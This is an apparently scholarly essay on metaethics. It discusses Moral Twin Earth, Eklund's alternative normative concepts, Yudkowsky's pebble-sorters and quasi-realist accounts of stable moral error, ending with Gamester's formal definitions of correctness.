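Relationalists let Ana and Ben judge by different standards, but Ben might differ from Ana more deeply, by using a different concept. Suppose people in his country use the word "good" much as Ana does, to recommend stories, decide which to reread and advise young writers, but apply it only to endings that answer every question the story has raised. When Ben says that this ending isn't good, his statement is true in his language, because nobody learns whether the brother comes home.

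If Ben's word "good" means something different from Ana's, she can call his verdict correct without giving up her own. A German who says that a bottle contains *Gift* is right if it contains poison, and an English speaker who says that it isn't a gift doesn't contradict him. Relationalists who hold that each person's standard is part of what they say treat every dispute like Ana and Ben's in roughly this way. But the German doesn't use *Gift* to choose presents, whereas Ben uses his word "good" to make the same kinds of choices that Ana makes with hers. Philosophers have argued since 1991 about how much that similarity matters.

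### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is some chemical other than H₂O. People there call this liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H₂O, so a visitor from Earth who has learned the chemistry has nothing left to argue about with them.

Some moral realists hoped to explain moral words in a similar way. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defines naturalist moral realism as the view that objective natural facts make some moral claims true, whatever anyone's stance. Such a realist has to explain how "right" comes to refer to one natural property and not another. Richard Boyd and other Cornell realists appealed to causes. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of a world where maximising happiness is the property that causally regulates people's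 praise and blame. On the causal theory, "right" in that world refers to this property.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied by imagining a second planet, Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "right" to praise, blame and decide, as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the word. Suppose that on Earth the property is maximising happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it is obeying certain rules, one of which forbids killing the innocent. A surgeon from each planet stands beside a patient whose organs would save five other people. The surgeon from Earth says it is right to kill the patient, and the surgeon from Moral Twin Earth says it isn't.

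1. On the causal theory, "right" refers to maximising happiness when the first surgeon uses it, and to obeying the rules when the visitor does.
2. Killing the patient would maximise happiness and break the rules.
3. So both surgeons speak truly, and they don't contradict each other.
4. But they plainly disagree about whether it is right to kill the patient.
5. So the causal theory is wrong about "right".

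The intuition in the fourth line is the opposite of the one people have about water, because nobody would tell the surgeons that they had merely mistranslated each other.

Horgan and Timmons aimed their thought experiment at more than Boyd's theory. Freiman (2014) writes in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that it purports to show that, on any naturalist theory that gives moral words fairly definite referents, two worlds could be alike in every relevant natural fact and still differ in their moral facts. This result is unwelcome because naturalists hold that the natural facts entail the moral ones. In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) also used the case to revive Mackie's complaint that objective moral facts would be strange. They argued that if an act's moral features depend on its other features, realists have to explain the dependence, as one can explain how the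 mind depends on the body.

The fourth line has drawn most of the objections. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuition behind it in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) objects that the example is underdescribed and loses its force when someone adds the missing details. That seems fair, because if the surgeons had talked for years, agreed on every prediction and learned exactly how each other's word worked, it would be less obvious that either should say "You're mistaken about what is right."

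The same article suggests that naturalism can be kept along with the conflict if moral judgements describe natural properties, but the last "ought" before action, with which a person settles what to do, expresses an attitude. The surgeons then both speak truly, about two different properties, and still conflict because one is for killing the patient and the other is against it. Stevenson called this kind of conflict a disagreement in attitude.

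This is a good reply to Horgan and Timmons, because we can't tell from the sense that two people disagree whether they disagree about a fact. But, as on the built-in view, Ana can call Ben's verdict true only because she doesn't reject what he said.

### Asking which concept to use

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asked what would follow if both communities did speak truly. He restates the problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), starting from the idea of a normative role, which is whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from the use of other words. A review of the 2017 book gives examples of what the role might include, such as settling deliberation and accompanying criticism of the people who act. Two concepts are conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role but ascribe different properties.

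Eklund marks the other community's concepts with a star. The surgeons may then agree that one ought to kill the patient and that one ought* not to. Each community knows the truths it states with its own concepts. Each may also find the other's conduct abhorrent or, in the case of the community with the starred concepts, abhorrent*.

If someone asks which concept we *ought* to use, the answer may well be "ought". If she asks which concept we *ought\** to use, the answer may equally well be "ought*". She could ask what reasons there are for preferring one of them, but the other community has reasons* for preferring the other. However she words the question, she has to use one set of concepts to ask it. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he borrows from Tristram McPherson.

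Some realists needn't be alarmed. They can hold that there are mind-independent facts about what one ought to do, and equally mind-independent facts about what one ought* to do, and claim nothing more. Eklund calls this mere realism. He thinks that many realists want something stronger, which he calls ardent realism. According to Drake's (2020) review of the book, the motivating thought is that reality itself values certain ways of valuing and acting. An ardent realist who thinks the patient should live won't be content to hear that this is what one ought* to do, because she wants reality itself to favour that outcome.

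That would require some concepts to be privileged over their rivals, and Eklund doubts that anyone can say what privilege is. If "privileged" means something normative, such as "the concept we ought to use", the other community will have its own counterpart, "privileged*", and its value concept will be privileged*. If "privileged" means something descriptive, it seems to change the subject. Suppose a realist calls a concept privileged when it helps societies to last. The surgeon can know that "ought" has this feature and still wonder whether to be guided by it. If another philosopher proposes that the privileged concept is the one most societies have used, the realist can only answer that we *ought* to care more about lasting.

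An ardent realist may instead deny that conflicting alternatives are possible. If a word's normative role, meaning its role in guiding action, fixes its reference, then any word with the same role as "ought" refers to the same property, whatever its users apply it to. One of the two surgeons would then be mistaken, as Horgan and Timmons's intuition suggests. But Eklund finds it mysterious how such a role could pick out a property. He adds that a community might have normative concepts so unlike ours that none is the counterpart of "ought", and that one could still wonder which system of concepts to use. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that fixing reference by role would do nothing to secure ardent realism, and that an ardent realist can meet Eklund's main challenge without it.

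One could also insist that some concepts are privileged but that nobody can say how. Eklund calls this strategy rather desperate. He is inclined to think that the further question is illusory. If he is right, we would have to give up only what the ardent realist adds to mere realism.

### Whether expressivists do better

Blackburn could say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, without believing in the kind of moral facts that realists describe. Expressivists might hope to reach ardent realism's conclusions without believing in such facts either. Eklund argues that they can't, or at least that any method they could use is also available to everyone else.

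Blackburn's method lets expressivists copy what mere realists say, but mere realism doesn't break the symmetry between the two communities. Copying ardent realists is harder, because nobody has made clear what ardent realists are trying to say. An expressivist could decide that "reality favours sparing the patient" means only that one objectively ought to spare him. Then she can say it, but so can any mere realist, and the other community can say the starred version.

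Gibbard's idea of a last "ought" before action looks more promising. When all the facts are in and someone asks what to do, perhaps she has to use some concept with this role, whichever planet she comes from. Eklund grants that this may be so, but it doesn't follow that every concept with the role applies to the same acts. R. M. Hare, a predecessor of the expressivists, had tried to supply the missing step. He held that moral judgements prescribe, apply to all similar cases and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features. If the derivation worked, a realist could use it too. And the more specific the features are, the easier it is to imagine people whose judgements have slightly different features, and to ask why we shouldn't judge as they do.

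Deflationism gives expressivists one more argument. If Ana approves of sparing the patient, she can say that one ought to spare him and that this is true. Since "ought*" has the same role, she can also express her approval by saying that one ought* to spare him, and call that true as well. She therefore applies both words to the same acts. Eklund replies that this happens only because she uses both words to express her approval, and that it has nothing to do with what reality favours.

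His reply is right about ardent realism, but the argument also affects the question about correctness. An expressivist who thinks the foreign surgeon's word has the same role as "ought" will translate it as "ought", and will then call his verdict false whenever she disagrees with it. So she never reaches Eklund's starting point, where each community speaks truly with its own concept. The argument that she can't call Ben's verdict correct applies to the surgeon as well.

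Camil Golub defended expressivism against Eklund in 2022 along similar lines. If the other community's concepts don't compete with ours, we can ignore them. If they do, then what "ought" refers to, for them as well as for us, is an ordinary normative question, and we can argue that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks what would make ours true. If Golub answers that the world does, realists can say the same. If he answers that proper inquiry supports our claims, he has to explain why inquiry that starts from the other concept wouldn't support theirs. Golub correctly describes what people do when they argue about right and wrong, but the other community can do the same, so his description doesn't show that the world makes either side's claims true.

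### Knowing every "ought" and still having to decide

Justin Clarke-Doane reached a related conclusion in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) by comparing ethics with mathematics. He is a pluralist about much of mathematics. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), he repeats the remark that God created a unique set of integers "but myriad variations on other structures". For example, some theories of sets include the axiom of choice, and others include its negation. If each consistent theory truly describes its own kind of set, a mathematician who knows this can stop worrying about whether the axiom is true.

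Pluralism brings no such relief to the surgeon. She may know that one ought to kill the patient, that one ought* not to, and that both facts are equally real, but she still has to decide whether to kill him. Clarke-Doane's argument depends on this difference. If knowing that she ought to kill him were enough by itself to settle whether to do it, it would still be enough after she learned that she ought* not to. Since it is not enough then, it was never enough by itself.

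G. E. Moore argued that one can grant that an act has some natural property, such as maximising happiness, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane presents his argument as a radical version of Moore's, in which even the normative facts don't settle practical questions. He concludes that realism and objectivity, which philosophers widely treat as the same thing, are in tension. If every "ought" has its own facts, a realist has many facts, but they don't give the surgeon a single answer.

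As people normally use "ought", accepting "I ought to kill him" involves coming down in favour of the act. One could therefore object that nobody who sincerely accepts it can treat the matter as still open, unless she is weak-willed. But if accepting the sentence takes a practical stance as well as a belief, then the belief alone didn't settle the question, so the objection supports Clarke-Doane's view more than it undermines it. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), he explicitly claims only that knowing what we ought to do, "factually construed", doesn't settle what to do.

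Eklund's more awkward doubt is that "what to do" may be only another way of saying "what I ought to do", in which case the other community can ask what to do*. But he allows that the question may call for a decision rather than a belief, so that expressivism is true of it even if it is false of "ought". This reading seems better, because the surgeon can hold any number of beliefs about what she ought and ought* to do, but she can't both kill the patient and spare him, so she has to decide. Her decision ends the deliberation but doesn't show that "ought" was the correct concept to use.

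### The pebble-sorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, had already described an extreme case of judges with a different concept. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), he imagines a species whose members think that the most important thing in the world is to make correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps have 23 or 29 pebbles. A leader named Biko proclaims a heap of 91 correct, and his followers build many more. Over the centuries, educated people come to feel that 91 is wrong, and they scatter even Biko's heap. Two countries later fight a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1,957 are correct, which ends when a philosopher exhibits a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

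The story never states the rule, but a reader can work out that a heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. So the pebble-sorters can be mistaken, and can learn that they are, by a standard that outsiders can state better than they can. We can check any heap without making a value judgement of our own. If they ask whether a heap of 13 is correct, we can say yes and still have no reason to build one.

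When we call the pebble-sorters' verdict correct, we agree with it. They judge that the heap has a prime number of pebbles, or something equivalent, and we think so too, although we don't care whether it does. So we haven't done what Ana wanted to do, which was to call a verdict correct while rejecting it.

Yudkowsky wrote the story as a warning about artificial minds. The pebble-sorters are about to build a self-improving AI, and most of them assume that a powerful enough mind would see which heaps are correct. They think a mind that favoured heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be dangerous. One reader commented that a superintelligent machine would notice that they were talking about primes, and would build the right heaps if they had programmed it to make "correct" ones. That is plausible, but which heaps the machine built would depend on that programming. A machine programmed to make heaps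 of 8 could know every truth about primes and still make heaps of 8, just as we know about primes without building heaps.

### "Right" as the name of our own standard

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky describes two ways to read a word such as "sexy". Who counts as sexy can vary with the admirer, or the word can stand for one particular taste, so that only the person admired matters. Yudkowsky reads "right" in the second way, as the name of a fixed and enormously complicated standard that covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. On this reading, if a pill made him want to kill people, killing them still wouldn't be right, because "right" doesn't mean "whatever I want at the time".

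The standard also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. Nobody can write the standard out, and his present opinions only approximate it, so he can be wrong about what is right. Yudkowsky compares the Moorean question of why things that meet this standard are right to asking why 4 equals 4, because "right" and "meets this standard" refer to the same thing.

On this account the pebble-sorters have views about what is p-right, as he puts it, and none about what is right. We and they can agree that one p-should split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and that it isn't something one should do. He sees no disagreement in saying that we are better than they are because we care about sentient lives, and that they are p-better than we are because they care about heaps.

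Readers objected that this is still relativism, since a pebble-sorter could have written the same essay with "right" and "p-right" swapped. Yudkowsky denied being a relativist. A relativist would say that sorting pebbles is right for the pebble-sorters, whereas he said it isn't right for anyone, including them. In his view it is only p-right, and we have no more reason to care about that than about any other property of heaps. He thought the charge was tempting only to someone who takes "better" and "p-better" to be rival opinions about the same thing.

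Yudkowsky is correct that his view doesn't make the rightness of an act depend on who judges it. But the objection about exchanging the words concerns how "right" gets its meaning, and on that point he has much in common with a relativist such as Dreier. The reference of each speaker's word depends on that speaker's own mind, and both speakers say something true. In Eklund's terms he is a mere realist, since on his view there are facts about what is right and facts about what is p-right, and nothing outside us gives the first set priority. He doesn't seem troubled by this, and writes that if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, it would still be "your own decision to follow it". Clarke-Doane's argument reaches much the same conclusion.

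The surgeons are a harder case for Yudkowsky than the pebble-sorters. Hardly anyone thinks a heap of 13 pebbles expresses an opinion about morality, so it is easy to agree that we and the pebble-sorters are talking about different things. It is much harder to say this about two people arguing over a patient's life. Yudkowsky is reluctant to say it about human beings because he expects people with normal brains to share most of what "right" refers to, though he admits they may not share all of it. Whether Ana and Ben mean the same thing by "good" would then depend on whether the same arguments would eventually move them both, and neither can discover that by reflecting on what they mean.

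### A norm for some and a description for others

"Correct by its own concept" is a real norm for people who use the concept. Biko was wrong about 91, and his descendants, as pebble-sorters, had a reason to scatter his heaps. For anyone else, the phrase describes how a verdict relates to a property, as someone might call a move legal in a game they aren't playing. If Ana tells Ben that his verdict is correct by his concept of "good", she is telling the truth, but he might reasonably feel that she hasn't conceded anything.

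Some philosophers would say the same of Ana's own verdicts. Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, describes pluralists who hold that truths about what one ought to do are always relative to some system or standpoint. Even if they are right, Ana's concept has a role for her that Ben's does not, because she uses it to decide what to read, what to praise and how to write. If Clarke-Doane is right, no further fact about her concept could make it binding on her, and only an ardent realist who had found out what privilege is could show that she ought to have used Ben's.

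It can also be too easy to call a verdict correct by the judge's own concept. For any set of verdicts, however confused, some concept would make them all true. Biko's followers could have said that by "correct" they meant "prime, or 91", and then they would never have made a mistake. The pebble-sorters' later behaviour counts against this. They gave up 91 with regret and kept 13, and they stopped a war when someone showed them two smaller heaps, which suggests that they had been trying to track something that Biko got wrong. Before Ana can call Ben's verdict correct by his own concept, she needs similar evidence about which concept he has, and that evidence can't consist only of the verdict she is assessing.

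## Whether one's own deepest verdicts can be wrong, 1998–2022

An outsider can check the pebble-sorters' verdicts by counting pebbles, but expressivists have no such fact to appeal to in Ana's case. Ana still admits that she may be wrong about the ending, and those who want to preserve ordinary talk about value must explain what she is admitting.

Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, shows why this is difficult. Someone who believes that grass is green but says she might be mistaken means that her belief may not represent the world accurately. If Ana's verdict is a kind of approval, she can't mean this when she says that it might be mistaken.

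### Blackburn's proposal

Simon Blackburn gave the best-known answer in a short passage of *Ruling Passions* (1998). He listed some qualities he admired: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Other people have bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thought it would be "unpardonably smug" to make an exception of himself. So when he fears that one of his opinions is mistaken, he fears that it comes from some defect and wouldn't survive if he improved. To find out, he would rely on some of his opinions while he examined others, like sailors repairing their ship at sea, who always need some planks to stand on.

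On this account, Ana may fear that the ending seems good to her only because she has read few stories with open endings, or because she hurried through the middle. She doesn't have to compare her verdict with a fact that lies beyond everyone's verdicts. She relies on other verdicts of her own, such as that careful readers judge better than careless ones. (These are what Gibbard called norms for accepting other norms.)

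But Ana's idea of an improvement may itself improve. Bex-Priestley imagines a hall of hypothetical observers, arranged by how well informed and sensitive they are. Suppose Ana's ideal is Irene, but Irene would rather be like Jon. Ana should then defer to Irene on this, and Jon may in turn prefer to be like Karen. The series may stop at Edna, who is content as she is. Bex-Priestley takes the truth to be whatever no later observer would give up if the series goes on for ever, or whatever everyone in the circle agrees on if it loops back to Irene. Ben's series may not lead to Edna, even if Ana's does.

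### Egan's objection

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan granted that Blackburn's account explains many of our worries about moral error, but thought it fails for stable verdicts. A verdict is stable if no change the judge would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), Ridge pointed out that the judge might endorse a series of changes now, at the end of the series, or at each step as she takes it. He preferred to define stability by what she would endorse at each step, because then she would have no rational way to abandon a stable verdict.

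Suppose that Ana's verdict that the ending is good and Ben's verdict that it is bad are both stable. Their disagreement is then fundamental, which means that it would remain after each of them had made every change that he or she counts as an improvement. Egan's objection runs as follows:

1. On Blackburn's account, Ana's verdict is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to abandon it.
2. If her verdict is stable, no improvement would lead her to abandon it.
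3. So she can't think that her verdict is both stable and mistaken.
4. But she can think this of Ben's verdict. She need only think that the ending is good and that no change Ben would welcome could bring him round.

Ana therefore knows, before she looks at the story again, that she is safe from a kind of error that Ben could make. Egan thinks that nobody has such a guarantee. He also thinks that stable verdicts can be wrong, and a good example is the coherent Caligula that Gibbard worried about. Even if Caligula aims only to make others suffer, and no change he would welcome could move him, most people will still say that he is wrong. Blackburn now looks unpardonably smug, and a quasi-realist who agrees with Egan on both points has to give up Blackburn's account.

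Ridge doubts that the position is coherent, because every other quasi-realist can claim the same guarantee. If Ana and Ben both accept Blackburn's account, each will conclude that their own stable verdict can't be wrong, though the two verdicts contradict each other. He notes that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon endorsed versions of the objection.

Egan's argument threatens even the first strength of separability, under which Ana can accept that she may be mistaken. On Blackburn's account, she can accept this only about errors she could correct.

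### Whose idea of an improvement?

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. The first is that a verdict is true if nothing Ana could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. The second, which is the only one Blackburn accepts, is that a verdict is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. A reader might be so proud of her speed that she would never count slow reading as an improvement. Her verdict on the ending may then be stable but mistaken, because slow reading really would improve her and would overturn the verdict.

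This works for the proud reader because we approve of slow reading and she doesn't, but it is much harder for Ana to apply to herself. Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015, as Bex-Priestley reports, that Blackburn still hadn't described a coherent state of mind for someone who thinks she may be stably mistaken. Ana would have to think both that no change she counts as an improvement will make her give up her verdict and that she might give it up after becoming the sort of reader she approves of. These thoughts conflict, because the changes she approves of are the ones she counts as improvements.

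Blackburn also said that a false belief can always be improved in at least one way, by replacing it with the truth. Beddor objects in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that this makes the account circular. Blackburn set out to explain the fear of error as a fear that one's verdict wouldn't survive improvement, and he now explains improvement partly as the removal of error.

### "Would" and "could"

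Ridge thinks Köhler's two thoughts are consistent. He says that his pen would fall to the floor if he dropped it, but he also allows that it might not, because he isn't completely certain that no fairy would hold it up. "Would" here concerns situations much like the actual one, while "might" covers everything he hasn't ruled out. In the same way, Ana can believe that her verdict would survive every improvement and also allow that it might not.

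Ridge's example is his belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He can't imagine what would rationally lead him to give it up, but he admits this may be a failure of imagination. Clever people have argued that nothing is really good, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their view no chance. Only someone who was completely certain that no possible improvement could change her verdict would have to consider it immune from error. Ridge thinks such certainty is already a vice, and that the fault would lie with her, not with expressivism.

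Gamester finds a gap in this reply. Ridge can say that the pen would fall and that it could fail to fall, but not that it could both fall and not fall. Likewise, Ridge has shown that Ana can think "My verdict is stable, and it could be mistaken", but not that she can think "My verdict could be both stable and mistaken". She can think that Ben's verdict could be both, so the asymmetry between her verdict and his remains.

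Bex-Priestley reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Even if Ana isn't certain that her verdict is stable, she can ask what would follow if it were. On Blackburn's account she has to accept that, necessarily, if a verdict of hers is stable then it is true. No realist would accept this. Ridge had discussed a similar case, in which Ana imagines becoming immovable later, and replied that she could judge that later self by her present standards and find her dogmatic. His reply is fair, but it doesn't help with Ana's current verdict, which may already be stable by her present standards without her knowing it.

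There are then three possible responses. One can hope that everybody's improvements lead to the same verdicts, so that nobody is ever stably wrong. One can say that Caligula's verdicts are true for him. Or one can accept that one has a guarantee against stable error that others lack, as Bex-Priestley does. He points out that Ana may still doubt every verdict she has, and needn't think herself a better judge than other people. She only has to believe that she could correct her mistakes, which he thinks is healthier than fearing that she can never reach the truth. Accepting the guarantee also gives expressivists a claim that realists deny, whereas Kramer had concluded that quasi-realists and realists don't differ.

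This is easy to accept when the other person is Caligula, who is worse than Ana in ways she already cares about. Ben, however, has read the story as carefully as she has. Gamester thinks that if Ben's outlook is less informed or less coherent than Ana's, she has a reason to trust her own outlook other than its being hers. If his outlook is no worse by her own standards, she has no such reason, and the guarantee is arbitrary.

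### Smugness as a fault in conversation

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice of conversation, and a craven lack of confidence as the opposite vice. A good conversational partner avoids both by not expecting others to be readier to change their minds than she is, and quasi-realists can do this as well as anyone. Lenman adds that by talking to each other, people normally presuppose that their disagreement isn't fundamental. He imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose morals are so alien that arguing with them would be useless, and he sees no point in calling them wrong.

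Gamester asks what we should say if the Others came to Earth and we had to live with them. Whether or not they come, Lenman's reply about conduct does not address Egan's objection, which is about what Ana can coherently think. She could listen to Ben with perfect courtesy and still be unable to think that her own stable verdict may be wrong.

Lenman also argues that expressivists shouldn't want more than this. Sharon Street had argued in 2011 that anyone who believes in mind-independent values faces a dilemma about evolution. Either evolution shaped our moral tendencies to track those values, which she considers scientifically indefensible, or it didn't, and we have no reason to trust the tendencies. Quasi-realists who imitated realists completely would face the same dilemma. Gibbard replied that they should imitate only a "tempered" realist, who has standards for trusting moral judgements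 but doesn't treat them as indicators of separate facts. Lenman concludes that we need only worry about being isolated from one another, not from moral truth. He has a principled reason to stop there, but his position won't satisfy anyone who shares Egan's sense that even a stable verdict might be wrong.

Horgan and Timmons gave another reply in 2015. According to Gamester, they appealed to the common view that it can be rational to keep one's judgement when an equally competent person disagrees. But Egan's complaint is that Ana can't admit that Ben could be right, and she should be able to admit this even if she may keep her verdict. Gamester adds that the view Horgan and Timmons appealed to makes fundamental disagreement more likely. If Ana and Ben thought instead that equals who disagree should suspend judgement, each would count suspending judgement as an improvement, and they would stop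 disagreeing.

### Doubt as a lack of certainty

Beddor favours a theory of "might" on which someone who says "It might be raining" expresses some credence, or degree of confidence, that it is raining, rather than describing anyone's evidence. On this theory, when Ana says "I believe the ending is good, but I might be mistaken", she reports a belief that the ending is good and expresses some credence that it isn't. This is coherent as long as one can believe something without being certain of it.

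In Beddor's example, Ava has written a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong, but she says that her belief might be mistaken even if it survives every improvement. On Blackburn's account, this means that her belief might not survive every improvement even if it does, which is incoherent. On Beddor's account, it means that she has some credence that eating meat isn't wrong, given that her belief survives. She can therefore doubt her own stable verdicts just as she doubts other people's. If Beddor is right, expressivists don't have to accept Bex-Priestley's conditional, because it follows from Blackburn's analysis of doubt and not from expressivism alone.

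Mark Schroeder had also objected that, on Blackburn's account, "It might not be wrong to eat meat" means the same as "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were an idealised agent". Expressivists insist that the two sentences differ in meaning without the "might", because the first expresses an attitude and the second reports what someone's attitude would be. It is hard to see why adding the same word to both should make them equivalent. Beddor avoids this problem by starting from a general account of "might".

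Beddor then has to explain how attitudes can come with credences, which Ridge also assumes in his reply. Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that someone can be almost certain that an act is slightly wrong, or only half convinced that it is very wrong. Degrees of disapproval can't capture both how sure she is and how wrong she thinks the act is. Beddor builds on a proposal by Andrew Sepielli that separates the strength of approval from the severity of the blame approved of. In its simplest form, being almost certain that eating meat is slightly wrong is strongly approving of mild blame for people who eat it, and being half convinced that it is very wrong is moderately approving of severe blame. Beddor must also explain why such approval should obey the laws of probability, since it isn't obvious what a 0.8 degree of approval would be.

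If that can be done, Beddor has the best answer to Egan about Ana's state of mind. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the ending is good. Beddor can say what her remaining doubt is, but he doesn't say what would make her verdict incorrect.

### Three strategies for explaining correctness

Gamester tries to say what makes a verdict correct, and distinguishes three strategies that an expressivist might use.

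One option is to justify talk of moral facts and then say that a correct verdict fits them. Expressivists usually justify such talk through deflationism. But deflationism lets Ana say "It is a fact that the ending is good" only because she already judges it good. It lets her restate her verdict without helping her understand how the facts might differ from what she thinks.

Another response is to reject the question. If "It is correct to judge that eating meat is wrong" means no more than "Eating meat is wrong", then whatever makes eating meat wrong also makes the judgement correct, and identifying it is a matter for ethics. Blackburn took this line in 2009, and admitted that he was "not very forthcoming" about what moral error is. Gamester finds this reply frustrating because he wants to know how an attitude could be correct at all, and answering by doing ethics only expresses another attitude.

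Gamester's own strategy is to explain correctness without mentioning moral facts. On a crude version, a verdict is correct if and only if I agree with it. That would make me infallible, so he needs a version that leaves enough room for error.

### Gamester's definitions

A judge's outlook is all of her verdicts, including those on how to form and revise verdicts. One outlook is better than another *by a judge's own lights* if this follows from her standards for judging together with the non-evaluative facts. For example, if Ana values attentive reading and Ben reads more attentively than she does, his outlook is in that respect better than hers by her own lights. Gamester assumes that whether someone is sensitive or mature is a non-evaluative fact, an assumption he admits is controversial.

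He then defines four further ideas:

- **Accessibility.** Outlook *x* is accessible from outlook *y* if one can get from *y* to *x* by a series of changes, each of which is an improvement by the lights of the outlook it changes.
- **The reachable set.** This contains an outlook and every outlook accessible from it. (Gamester calls it an "improvement\* set", with an asterisk to show that these are changes the judge takes to be improvements.)
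- **Stable points.** An outlook is a stable point for *p* if it includes the verdict that *p* and so does every outlook accessible from it.
- **Favouring.** A set of outlooks favours *p* if every outlook in the set either is a stable point for *p* or has one accessible from it.

A judge's standards may change as she makes improvements, so she may end up with an outlook she wouldn't have approved of at the start. A set favours *p* only if she can still reach a lasting verdict that *p* whichever improvements she makes.

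Let *w* be my present outlook and *W* its reachable set. Gamester's first formula is:

- It is determinately correct to judge that *p* if and only if *W* favours *p*.
- It is determinately incorrect to judge that *p* if and only if *W* favours not-*p*.

He includes the word "determinately" because some questions have no definite answer. Tapping someone's shoulder to get his attention is permissible and punching it is impermissible, but no amount of inquiry would reveal exactly how much force is too much. Under the formula, it is indeterminate whether *p* if *W* favours neither *p* nor not-*p*.

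### Ana's five outlooks

Suppose Ana now counts both wider reading and slower reading as improvements. Reading widely would lead her to trust a story's first effect and distrust close analysis, and reading slowly would do the reverse. After either change, she would no longer see the other as an improvement. Let *p* be the verdict that the ending is good.

| Outlook | What Ana has done | Her verdict | Accessible outlooks | Stable points within reach |
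|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Read the story once | *p* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | For *p* and for not-*p* |
| *a* | Read fifty other open endings | None yet | *c* | Only for *p* |
| *b* | Reread this story slowly | *p* | *d* | Only for not-*p* |
| *c* | Compared its first effect with that of the fifty | *p* | None | *c* itself, for *p* |
| *d* | Analysed how the writer avoids the hardest scene | Not-*p* | None | *d* itself, for not-*p* |

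*W* contains all five outlooks. It favours neither *p* nor not-*p*, because Ana can't reach a stable point for *p* from *b* or *d*, or one for not-*p* from *a* or *c*. So it is indeterminate whether the ending is good. Gamester remarks that in such a case one might as well flip a coin as inquire, at least on this question.

Now suppose that Ana, in *d*, would see it as an improvement to compare the story with many others, and that doing so would take her to *c*. Then *d* is no longer a stable point for not-*p*, and *c* can be reached from all the other outlooks. *W* therefore favours *p*, and her present verdict is determinately correct, though she might still judge the ending bad for a while on her way to *c*.

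If the extra step instead runs from *c* to *d*, then *W* favours not-*p*. Ana's present verdict is then determinately incorrect, even though she sincerely holds it and would keep holding it through much of her reading. So on this theory she can be wrong even without breaking a rule she would cite today.

Ana still can't be wrong about a verdict that *W* favours. Gamester replies that she can make sense of such an error by supposing that expressivism is false, because a realist's moral facts might not match any verdict she could reach. If expressivism is true, he thinks she doesn't need to make sense of it. She would have no reason to rely on her best efforts if they could lead her to a determinately wrong answer, and he counts it in a theory's favour that it rules this out. The first part of this reply gives Ana a doubt about metaethics, but she wanted one about the ending. The second part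 is more persuasive, but it explains only why she may trust her own inquiry, and Ben may trust his for the same reason.

### Bringing Ben into the formula

Suppose that *W* favours *p*, as it does if Ana can get from *d* to *c*. Ben judges the ending bad and sees no change as an improvement, so his reachable set, *V*, contains only his present outlook and favours not-*p*. Ben is then determinately wrong on the first formula, but Ana would be determinately wrong if the formula used *V* instead of *W*, so Egan's asymmetry returns.

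Gamester removes it by combining the two sets. The combined set favours a verdict only if both *W* and *V* favour it. Here they favour opposite verdicts, so it is indeterminate whether the ending is good, and neither Ana nor Ben is determinately mistaken.

He can't do this for everybody, since adding Caligula's reachable set would make it indeterminate whether torture is wrong. Gamester wants to include only reasonable outlooks, and thinks that an outlook is reasonable if it is no worse than his own by his own lights. But he might be mistaken about that too, so he treats "this outlook is reasonable" as one more verdict that improvement may confirm or overturn. *W*\* combines the reachable sets of all the outlooks that *W* favours calling reasonable. The amended formula is:

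- It is determinately correct to judge that *p* if and only if *W*\* favours *p*.
- It is determinately incorrect to judge that *p* if and only if *W*\* favours not-*p*.

If Ana's improvements would lead her to a settled view that Ben is reasonable, *W*\* includes his outlook, and the question about the ending is indeterminate. Suppose instead that Ben judges from a grudge against the writer and would never count dropping it as an improvement. If Ana's improvements would lead her to a settled view that this makes his outlook unreasonable, *W*\* excludes it. Her verdict is then determinately correct and his determinately incorrect, provided no other reasonable outlook conflicts with hers. They are still not on an equal footing, but this is because of his grudge.

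Gamester argues that nobody can press Egan's objection further. A critic would have to show that an outlook is reasonable even though *W* doesn't favour calling it reasonable. But any compelling argument for this is one that Ana ought to accept, so *W* would favour it after all. This is too quick, because an argument may be sound even if no change Ana would count as an improvement could lead her to accept it. She would then be in the position Egan described, though her error would be about Ben rather than the ending.

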